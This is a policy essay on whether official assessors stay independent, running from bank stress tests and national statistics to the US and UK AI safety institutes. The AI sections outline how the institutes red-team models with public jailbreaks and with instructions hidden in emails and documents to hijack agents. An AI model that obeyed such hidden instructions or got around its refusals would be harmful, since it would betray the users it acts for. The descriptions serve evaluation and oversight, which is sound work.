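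A supervisor can also publish a model's outputs instead of its method. Since 2019 the Fed has released the loss rates its models produce for sample loan portfolios. A bank can use them to judge whether the Fed is treating its loans unusually harshly, but it cannot calculate its own result exactly. More detailed samples make it easier for banks both to challenge their results and to game the test.

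Cleared outsiders can inspect the method in confidence, so that those being assessed cannot tune their results to it. This is the usual approach when publication would be dangerous, as with classified AI testing. Since 2012, a council of outside academics has advised the Fed on checking its models. Inspectors can look for tampering and outdated parameters, much as the researcher who reran Imperial's epidemic code checked that it produced the published numbers. But the public has to trust the inspectors, and the assessor usually picks them. They would be more convincing if someone else chose them and they could publish their objections without the assessor's permission. Even then, the banks' legal complaint would remain, because they could not challenge a formula they had not seen.

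Barr would instead separate capital requirements from the test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Supervisors would then be free to run varied and surprising tests to find weaknesses. Cook wants more exploratory scenarios of this kind alongside the main test. If a test does not set a bank's capital, the bank gains much less from gaming it and has a weaker claim to see the formula in advance. But bad results might also have less effect than in 2009, when firms that fell short had to raise capital.

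## How much does independence from government matter?

Between October 2025 and September 2026, Michael Barr voted against the Fed's stress test changes three times and kept his seat. A president can remove a Fed governor only for cause, which means something like misconduct rather than a policy disagreement. Neil Jacobs had no such protection when he ran NOAA during Hurricane Dorian. People describe this difference by calling the Fed independent, but a public body can be independent in some respects and not others. Outsiders can check who appoints and dismisses its head, who controls its budget, who decides when results come out, who sees them first, and who may contradict a minister in public.

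Control over the budget, the release date and early access to results each gives politicians a different way to put pressure on an assessor. A minister who controls the budget can punish an assessor slowly, without mentioning the result that annoyed him. One who controls the release date can hold back a bad figure until after an election. Early access gives a politician time to prepare an excuse or hint at the result in public. American presidents receive the monthly jobs figures the evening before publication, and on 1 June 2018 President Trump tweeted, an hour before the release, that he was looking forward to them. Investors correctly took this as a sign of good news.

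The table compares four bodies. SPI-M is the modelling subgroup of SAGE, as it worked during the Covid-19 pandemic.

| | US National Weather Service | SPI-M (UK) | Federal Reserve | European Banking Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the head? | NOAA's leaders choose the director; the president can dismiss NOAA's head at will | Government officials | The president nominates and the Senate confirms; dismissal only for cause | EU governments and the European Parliament; dismissal only for serious reasons |
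| Who controls the budget? | Congress, every year | It has none; universities pay most members | The Fed, from its own income | National supervisors pay about 60%, the EU about 40% |
| Who decides when results come out? | Forecasters, mostly on a fixed schedule | The government | The Fed | A board of national supervisors |
| Who sees them first? | Forecasters, with the public close behind | Officials and ministers | The Fed's staff and governors | National supervisors and the banks |
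| Who may contradict a minister? | Staff may discuss their science, but NOAA rebuked an office that did | Members, speaking as academics | Governors | The chair, who answers to national supervisors |

The Weather Service's independence looks weak on appointments and money but strong on timing. Officials in Washington have little chance to edit a hurricane forecast that is issued every six hours, and the pressure over Dorian led to a press statement rather than a changed forecast. SPI-M was almost the reverse. Its members had university jobs that no minister could take away, but officials chose the questions and what the public saw, including the outdated death projections of October 2020. The European Banking Authority does not depend on any single government, but the national supervisors who run its board have an interest in protecting their own countries' banks.

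In the top row, the Fed is the strongest of the four. In July 2025 its chairman, Jerome Powell, corrected President Trump on camera about the cost of renovating the Fed's buildings. Powell remained chairman until his term ended in May 2026.

These arrangements are easiest to test with official statistics. An inflation or budget deficit figure measures something that has already happened, so an outsider can sometimes measure it again.

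### Argentina's price index

In January 2007, with inflation above 10%, Argentina's government took direct control of the national statistics institute, INDEC, and fired the people who compiled the consumer price index. Official inflation then stayed in single digits, and economists suspected the government of making up the figures.

Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, tested this with prices from the website of a large supermarket in each of five Latin American countries. His software recorded the price of every product on sale each day from October 2007 to March 2011. He took the geometric mean of the daily price changes within each category, such as milk. If one carton of milk goes up 21% and another stays the same, the geometric mean is √(1.21 × 1.00) = 1.10, a rise of 10%. He then combined the categories using the official index's weights.

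Online prices gave inflation rates close to the official ones in countries where nobody suspected fraud. Average annual inflation in Chile was 3.00% online and 3.19% in the official figures for the same kinds of goods. In Venezuela it was 27.43% online and 29.38% officially. In Argentina, however, it was 20.14% online and 8.38% officially, and for most of the period the online rate was two to three times the official one. Over the three and a half years, online prices in Argentina more than doubled while the official index rose 35%.

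Cavallo looked for explanations other than manipulation. He got similar results from a second supermarket with richer customers and from an index of only those goods whose prices the government controlled. He also priced the 45 items in the official basic food basket, which Argentina used to measure extreme poverty. Their cost rose 91% according to online prices and 31% according to official data.

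Argentina's official and online inflation rates rose and fell together, which is odd if the official statisticians were simply using bad data. An index that rose by one third of the online rate each day almost reproduced the official figures. This suggests that somebody was scaling down the final number, which only a few people handle, instead of falsifying thousands of prices. The evidence of manipulation is very strong, though it covers only food and household goods from supermarkets in one city and does not show who changed the figures or how.

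The false index distorted other statistics that relied on it. Argentina's official poverty rate was 9.9%, but repricing the food basket raised the estimate to 25.9%.

Control over staff failed as a protection because the government could replace anyone who objected. The government also tried to silence outside critics. In February 2011 it sent economists letters threatening large fines and jail if they went on publishing their own inflation estimates, and most of them stopped. Seven provinces gave up their own indexes too. Cavallo's outside check survived because he collected his prices remotely, so the government could not reach the data. His website had already been publishing alternative figures for years, according to its own history, *Real Inflation Argentina* (2017). The International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina over its data in 2013, but the official index became credible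 again only after a new government took office in December 2015 and rebuilt it.

### Greece's deficit

Andreas Georgiou was accused of manipulating Greece's deficit figures after he had corrected them. Georgiou, a former IMF economist, took charge of the country's new statistics agency, ELSTAT, in August 2010. That November he sent Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, figures that put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of national output, up from the previous estimate of 13.6%. Eurostat accepted his figures without the reservations it had attached to earlier Greek ones.

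Critics accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify the spending cuts that Greece's lenders demanded. Greece had agreed to those terms in May 2010, three months before he started work, so his figures cannot have caused the rescue. The European Commission also stood by the agency. According to Proto Thema, a spokesman said the Commission had clearly stated its views on the reliability of the data for 2010 to 2015.

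The prosecution went on regardless. It began with a criminal investigation in 2011, followed by charges in 2013, an acquittal in 2016, and a second trial in 2017 that ended in a suspended two-year sentence (Amstat News, 2023). The court convicted Georgiou of breaching his duty by sending the figures to Eurostat without first putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board, not of falsifying them. The judges who had acquitted him had unanimously found the opposite, that he was following the European Statistics Code of Practice (American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021)). The code makes the head of a statistics office responsible for its methods and releases so that a committee cannot vote on the figures.

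Another court convicted Georgiou of "simple slander", an offence that covers true statements that damage someone's reputation. Greece's Supreme Court annulled that decision in May 2023, according to Amstat News' *Greek Government Withdraws Challenge, Removing Obstacle for Georgiou* (2023).

By then the European Court of Human Rights had ruled unanimously that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial over the breach of duty. *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025), a sympathetic account, complains that the Greek courts ignored testimony from European officials. The Supreme Court reopened the case in 2025 and annulled the conviction in September 2026, fifteen years after the investigation began (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Grecia, l'uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni*, 2026).

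Georgiou had the legal right to decide what to publish and when, and the figures stood, but he had no protection from prosecution for using that right. Eurostat was an effective outside check on the numbers because it could examine them and no Greek minister could overrule it, but it could not help Georgiou himself. Other statisticians could learn from his case that publishing an accurate figure can lead to fifteen years of legal proceedings, even when the law gives them the right to publish it.

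### The American jobs report

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the US Department of Labor, reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and said the numbers were "rigged in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad" (Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*).

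Revisions of this kind are routine, though these were unusually large. The BLS surveys employers every month, but many answer late, so it publishes a first estimate and revises it twice as the remaining answers arrive. A small change in measured growth can greatly change the reported number of new jobs. If 60% of employers reply in time and report growth of 0.1%, and the other 40% later report none, growth for the whole sample falls to 0.06%. In an economy with 160 million jobs, that reduces the gain from 160,000 to 96,000 without anyone having made a mistake.

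Trump offered no evidence of rigging, and the way the bureau works makes the charge implausible. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) points out that the commissioner plays no part in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before release. Four days before the 2024 election, the bureau reported that employers had added just 12,000 jobs. Diana Furchtgott-Roth, an economist who served in Trump's first administration, said anybody manipulating the data to help President Biden would have picked a higher number (Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data*).

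A stronger complaint was about accuracy. In September 2025 a comparison with employers' tax records suggested that the bureau had overstated job growth in the year to March by about 911,000 jobs. Trump's supporters presented this serious error as vindication. But the bureau found and published the error itself, through a check it makes every year, and the previous year's check had embarrassed the Biden administration in August 2024.

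Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the BLS, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, who had worked at the bureau since 2015. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that there has been no evidence of data manipulation. Hours before the vote, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since McEntarfer's dismissal. It has continued to publish bad news, reporting on 4 December 2026 that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, and revising the previous two months down by 78,000 jobs (PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026)).

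The figures therefore seem to have survived, but the bureau is weaker. Mutikani reports that more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. It has shrunk the sample behind the consumer price index and dropped about 350 producer price indexes, and a government shutdown prevented it from producing an unemployment rate for October 2025. The administration had also disbanded boards of outside experts that advised the bureau on its methods. Cuts like these can lower the quality of a statistic without anyone altering a number. They also make another large revision more likely, and therefore another accusation of manipulation.

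The commissioner's four-year term failed as a protection because the law allows a president to end it early, though earlier presidents had mostly chosen not to. Career staff still compiled the numbers and released them on dates fixed in advance. The numbers could also still be checked against the tax records, which cover nearly all jobs, and against estimates from private firms such as the payroll company ADP.

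Congress probably cannot protect an agency head's term by allowing removal only for cause. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that presidents may fire the heads of independent agencies at will, except at the Fed, even where a law says otherwise (Sherman 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*). The same rule would apply to the head of any new agency that Congress created to test AI models.

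The exception also has limits. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, the governor who criticised the timing of the stress test, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The court voted five to four to let her stay while she fights the case, but noted in a footnote that he could try again with proper notice. The Justice Department had also opened a criminal investigation of Powell, which it ended in April. Both episodes resemble Georgiou's in that an allegation about something else becomes more useful to a government when the law prevents it from dismissing someone over a decision.

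### The UK Statistics Authority

McEntarfer had nobody with official standing outside the administration to say that the president was wrong. American statistics agencies answer to a chief statistician who works in the White House budget office. Britain has a body whose job includes saying such things, the UK Statistics Authority. Parliament created it in 2007, and it reports to Parliament instead of to a minister. Its regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, writes a code of practice, checks whether government departments follow it, and can withdraw a statistic's official accreditation. It also writes public letters when politicians misuse a number. It does not produce statistics itself.

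In 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the accreditation of police crime figures in England and Wales after evidence emerged that officers were not recording some crimes. Inspectors later estimated that the police had failed to record about one in five crimes reported to them.

The letters have a weaker effect on their targets. In September 2017 the authority's chairman, David Norgrove, told Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, that his claim about Britain regaining control of £350 million a week after Brexit was "a clear misuse of official statistics". The figure ignored money that Britain got back. Johnson accused Norgrove of distorting his words and defended the number again a few months later. The authority cannot fine anyone or order a correction, but it can give journalists and opponents a nonpartisan judgement, as the regulator did with the October 2020 slide. Such a judgement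 would help an accused forecaster. If an American equivalent had existed in 2019, the Birmingham office would not have needed NOAA's leaders to defend it.

The watchdog is not fully separate from the producer, because the authority also oversees the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which compiles the main economic figures. The authority's regulators can and do criticise the ONS in public, but they share a board with it, and that board has an interest in both looking good.

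Independence did not keep the ONS competent either. In October 2023 it suspended its main unemployment estimates because too few households were answering the survey behind them. An official review by Robert Devereux in 2025 attributed most of its troubles to its own management. The ONS is stricter than its American counterpart about early access, though. In July 2017 ministers stopped receiving its figures the day before the public.

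### Does independence produce trust?

If formal independence made people trust an institution, trust in the Fed should be steadier than trust in the Weather Service. The large polling series rarely cover the Weather Service, so they don't allow a clean comparison. The tornado surveys and the phone records from Hurricane Irma can't show how independence affects trust either, because the service's place in government had not changed since 1970.

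Public confidence in the Fed has changed a great deal while its legal position has stayed the same. Every April, Gallup asks Americans how much confidence they have in the Fed chairman "to do or to recommend the right thing for the economy". The share who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount" was above 70% for Alan Greenspan in 2001, 58% for Jerome Powell in 2020, and 36% for Powell in 2023, after the worst inflation in four decades. These answers partly reflect the chairman's fame, but trust in the European Central Bank as an institution also fell. In Eurobarometer, the EU's regular survey, roughly half of people in the eurozone said they tended to trust the bank before the financial crisis, and about a third did in 2013 and 2014, though its independence rests on a treaty that is extremely hard to change. People seem to judge central banks mainly by how the economy is doing.

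Such comparisons can also mislead, because governments tend to give independence to institutions whose decisions people will fight over. Interest rates make some people richer and others poorer, whereas almost everyone wants an accurate hurricane forecast. So the Fed being accused of manipulation more often than the Weather Service doesn't show that independence fails to protect credibility.

A change in one institution's status is a better test. In May 1997 the British government unexpectedly gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. Mark Spiegel, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compared the yields of ordinary government bonds with those of bonds that compensate investors for inflation. The gap between them, which measures the inflation investors expect, fell by roughly half a percentage point. Investors evidently thought an independent central bank would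 be more reliable. But they were professionals with money at stake, and they were also learning about a government that had been in office for less than a week.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is an example of how visible political control can damage public trust. The CDC belongs to a government department, and the president chooses its director. In polls by the health research organisation KFF, the share of people who trusted the CDC a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable information about the coronavirus fell from 83% in April 2020 to 67% in September. Among Republicans, it fell from 90% to 60%. During those months, President Trump publicly contradicted the CDC's director.

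In KFF's polls, trust in the CDC for vaccine information fell from 63% in September 2023 to 50% in September 2025, and this time the drop was among Democrats. Their trust fell from nearly nine in ten to fewer than two thirds, while Republicans' stayed at around four in ten. In the months before the second poll, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had replaced the agency's entire vaccine advisory committee, and the White House had fired the CDC's director less than a month after the Senate confirmed her. Polls taken two years apart can't isolate the effect of those decisions, but Republicans' trust didn't rise, as it should have if the administration's supporters had welcomed its control of the agency.

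## What are government AI safety institutes accused of?

Critics accuse the American institute, CAISI, of testing Chinese AI models for the benefit of American companies and of hiding its results since the summer of 2026. They also fear that the White House will influence its findings. Critics of Britain's institute, AISI, mostly question whether it can do its job when AI companies decide what it gets to test. Nobody has shown that either institute invented or altered a result.

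### How the institutes work

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the United States soon followed, and about ten countries now have something similar. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, only governments can test AI for dangers to national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. AI companies give the institute access to new models, often before release, and its staff test them.

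CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model, describes typical tests. To measure hacking ability, CAISI gave models 285 difficult hacking puzzles and 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and scored how powerful an attack they could build from each flaw. To measure safeguards, it sent the models 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, then repeated them with the most effective of 30 public "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. CAISI also tested for agent hijacking by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that a model was handling for a user, and counting how often the model obeyed them.

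The institutes report their findings to the company, to officials and sometimes to the public, but they can't block a release. AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, and the American tests are voluntary too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory testing, but even under that proposal CAISI could not stop a release. A bank that failed the 2009 stress test had to raise capital, whereas a model that does badly in a government test faces no automatic consequence.

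The table sorts the main accusations by the five charges and gives the state of the evidence in December 2026.

| Accusation | Charge | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI tests Chinese models to make American ones look good | Convenient question | Documents show that a presidential plan ordered the tests. Nothing shows that CAISI changed its methods to get the answer. |
| CAISI withholds results | Selective release | CAISI has stopped publishing. The order to stop, and the reasons for it, rest on unnamed sources. |
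| The White House will influence CAISI's findings | Shading or altered results | Two unnamed former officials describe an informal reporting line. Any effect on findings is only a fear. |
| Secret rules let the government favour some AI companies | None of the five | The secrecy is documented. Favouritism is only a fear. |
| The White House kept new models from AISI | None of the five | The request rests on unnamed sources, one of whom defended it. |
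| The institutes are too close to the companies they test | Capture | Dependence on the companies is documented. There is no evidence of lenient findings. |

### The DeepSeek tests

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download and run the models. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks.

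*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow planted malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, it answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

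Critics suspect that these tests served American industry in large part because of how politicians presented them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the announcement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that the findings could strengthen members of Congress who wanted to ban DeepSeek from government devices. One of them, Darin LaHood, said he hoped the findings would.

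Politicians also chose what CAISI studied. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. Representatives Moolenaar, a Republican, and Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, had earlier asked the institute to compare Chinese models with American ones, according to The Tribune's *US lawmakers urge AI Safety Institute to counter China's growing AI threat*. But a government can have good reasons to ask how capable and safe a rival's models are, and nothing shows that CAISI chose its methods to get the answer politicians wanted.

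The cost comparison is the weakest part of the 2025 announcement. NIST said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but it based this on a single American model, GPT-5 mini, which cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

Whether a comparison of safeguards is fair depends on its purpose. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI ran the Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, from downloaded weights on its own servers, but tested the American models with their companies' extra filters on. It warned that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, so the comparison could be unfair to the Chinese product when a business is choosing between two online services. It is fair for assessing criminal misuse, because a criminal can download the Chinese model and run it without any filters.

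Lutnick also concluded more than the tests supported. The tests showed that outsiders could easily misuse or hijack DeepSeek's models, which is a good reason for caution, but CAISI did not report that DeepSeek had built the models to attack their users.

### The case for CAISI

CAISI evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months.

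To combine the results of different benchmarks, CAISI used a method from exam marking called item response theory, which estimates students' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. Each model gets a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then rescaled the capabilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

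Several details count against the charge of bias. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks, which is the opposite of the 2025 result and unfavourable to American companies. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores to check that it was running the model properly, and said it had committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. The GLM-5.2 evaluation was similarly mixed. CAISI called that model probably the most capable one with downloadable weights at the time of its release, and reported that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried had worked. It also used a prompt recommended by the Chinese developer, without which the model's maths scores were 5–10% lower.

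The choice of benchmarks still matters a lot. DeepSeek V4 scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in all three maths contests and about the same in science, but much lower in hacking, abstract reasoning and one of the two software benchmarks. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, so a tester who cared mainly about maths and science would have found a smaller gap. But the best models score above 90% in the maths contests, which leaves little room to tell them apart. DeepSeek looked roughly level with the American models on the benchmarks it chose for its own report.

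Outsiders also cannot fully check CAISI's evaluation. Five of the nine benchmarks came from its 2025 evaluation, so it cannot have picked those after seeing DeepSeek V4's scores. The other four were new and included the three on which DeepSeek V4 was furthest behind. One of these three, a software test called PortBench, is not public. CAISI had good reason to keep it private, since a developer could train a model on published tasks, but outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are fair. For the hacking benchmark, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest of the score.

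The best check on CAISI's results comes from Britain's AI Security Institute. It tested the hacking ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and found that they performed like leading American-style closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI's own tests found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a model released four months earlier. The two institutes work together and share some software, and their agreement covers only hacking, but the British institute has less reason to flatter American companies.

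Chinese complaints have tended to be about American policy rather than the test results. In July 2026 the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted experts who said a reported American plan to ban Chinese models came from fear of losing technological dominance (Zhang 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). That may be a fair criticism of a ban, but it doesn't show that CAISI's scores are wrong.

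### Why CAISI stopped publishing

In April 2026 the government hired a new director for CAISI and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability. The NSA director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The order also called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release.

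A week later The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. CAISI would go on testing models for the government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story. The instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials reportedly objected that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, and said that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

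Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He agreed that the NSA should have a role in testing, but argued that open findings help other researchers. He also praised the DeepSeek reports for steering businesses away from unsafe Chinese models, a reason for publishing that would worry anyone who thinks the reports serve American industry.

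The pause was not immediate or complete. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July, and on 23 July CAISI and the UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its safety reports, and in November ABC News still described the institute as no longer publishing.

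CAISI's July publications fit the charge of selective release better than anything else in its record. Both reports were about Chinese models, so the public learned about their weaknesses while the government did not publish its tests of new American models. That pattern does not prove that anyone wanted to protect American companies. Officials may reasonably think it more dangerous to publicize what the strongest models can do, and those models are American. Anyone can also download a Chinese model and test it, so publishing results about it reveals less.

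Security is a strong reason to withhold some information, such as a working jailbreak or a step-by-step account of an attack, but a weaker reason to withhold a total score. The GLM-5.2 report gave scores for the hacking abilities of American models, including an early version of Mythos, without explaining how to carry out any attack. An assessor can release some results without releasing everything behind them, as the Fed does with its sample loan portfolios.

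### The secret framework

The White House says it finalised the voluntary testing framework on 1 August. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported later that month that the White House would not publish the framework. According to CBS News, it was still secret on 10 September.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 1 September it sued four government bodies for them. It wanted to know what the framework required, which companies had joined and what legal authority the government was relying on. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) supports rigorous testing but argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products, and that this administration has a history of using its powers to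 reward and punish companies.

The two sides reached an agreement in September. But the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The secrecy is therefore well documented, but favouritism is not. If the framework is voluntary, the government cannot use it to forbid a release, although a company that depends on federal contracts may not feel free to refuse. The fear has some basis, because earlier in 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". That dispute was about military contracts, so it shows that the government was willing to penalise an AI company, but not that it would manipulate a test to do so.

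This accusation concerns the decisions that follow an assessment, so none of the five charges quite covers it. Even if a test is accurate, the government could delay one company's model and let another's through. Outsiders can only check for this if they know the rules and how the government applied them to each company, and at present they know neither.

### Answering to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The AP cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

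Critics told the news agency they worried that politics could influence decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Nobody described a case in which this had happened. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute, but said that Trump had commissioned a report on the risks of AI and would keep the United States in the lead.

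Others think the arrangement could help CAISI, because staff with a line to the president could gain it influence and perhaps money. CAISI has no permanent director and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The hope is reasonable, since even an independent assessor does little good if ministers ignore it. But an informal reporting line leaves few records. When NOAA came under pressure over Hurricane Dorian, most of the pressure came through phone calls and a meeting from which no early drafts survive, and an inspector general had to reconstruct what happened.

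CAISI's silence makes the problem worse. The Birmingham forecasters could point to forecasts NOAA had already published, and anyone could see that the official statement did not match them. A classified evaluation leaves no public record that could be used to show whether anyone had interfered.

### Britain's dependence on goodwill

AISI is a directorate of a government department, so it lacks the protection that the UK Statistics Authority gets from reporting to Parliament. Ministers could cut its budget or close it without a new law. But most of the recent concern has been about its access to models.

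On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies finished testing them. Its unnamed sources said the request came from Cairncross's office. A senior American official, also unnamed, said that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The companies had launched new models two days before the report.

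Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access resumed after 17 days. They credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but warn that it can no longer take its access for granted.

The American government has a plausible reason to look first at American models that may be useful for cyberattacks. But AISI usually needs to see a model before release, when a company can most easily fix a problem. The episode also showed that a foreign government could interrupt AISI's work without any British minister agreeing. If AISI publishes nothing about a model, the public may not know whether the model passed, AISI kept the results private, or the testers never saw it. The bank stress tests had a similar gap, since Silicon Valley Bank failed without ever taking one.

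### Are the testers too close to the companies?

An institute that relies on voluntary access has a reason not to annoy AI companies, because publishing a damaging result may make it harder to get the next model. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it may need to assess. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to strengthen CAISI and give it more money. That could mean that CAISI does useful work, or that OpenAI finds it easier to deal with than other overseers.

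Staff can also move between government and the companies. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic but intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Her complaint was about ARIA, but AISI's staff could face similar temptations because the private sector pays much more.

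This shows only that capture is possible. Nobody has pointed to an AISI report that was gentler than the testers' own notes or an independent group's findings on the same models. CAISI's mixed verdicts on Chinese models are weak evidence either way, because the companies with influence in Washington are American.

### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages from it to a committee of MPs the next day. In one, the directors said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development, but that "how far this goes is highly uncertain". In the other, they said they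 believed, again with great uncertainty, that if nothing changed, AI's capabilities might outgrow people's ability to supervise it, which could cause serious harm (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

The letter came as Britain was about to take over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and Burnham used the same appearance to call for an international agreement on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. A sceptic could therefore suspect AISI of making its advice more alarming than the evidence justifies, either to support the prime minister's plans or to win a larger budget.

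There is no evidence that it did. The government's latest budget had already provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services, so the letter cannot have been written to win that money, although it could help with the next request. AISI's directors stated their uncertainty twice in the passages Burnham read out. The government published the whole letter the same afternoon, which was better than its handling of the death projections of October 2020. Burnham's summary was less careful, saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point", a phrase that does not appear in either passage.

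The main warning will be hard to score because it gives no probability or date, but other parts are easier to check. AISI had found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it put the doubling time at under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster (Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Tasks get 2.8 times longer in a year if their length doubles every eight months, and 5.3 times longer if it doubles every five. If AISI keeps publishing its measurements, anyone will be able to see by late 2027 which figure was closer.

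## Which safeguards carry over to AI safety institutes?

An AI safety institute could immediately start an accuracy record like the hurricane centre's, but only for claims about small, frequent events. The most useful claims would be those that outsiders could soon judge right or wrong by a rule the institute had set in advance. For example, the institute could estimate the probability that someone will publish a way around a new model's safeguards within 30 days of its release. It could also forecast whether a developer's fix will withstand a second round of attacks, or how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, will lag behind closed ones, which are available only through the companies that made them.

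### How far behind are open models?

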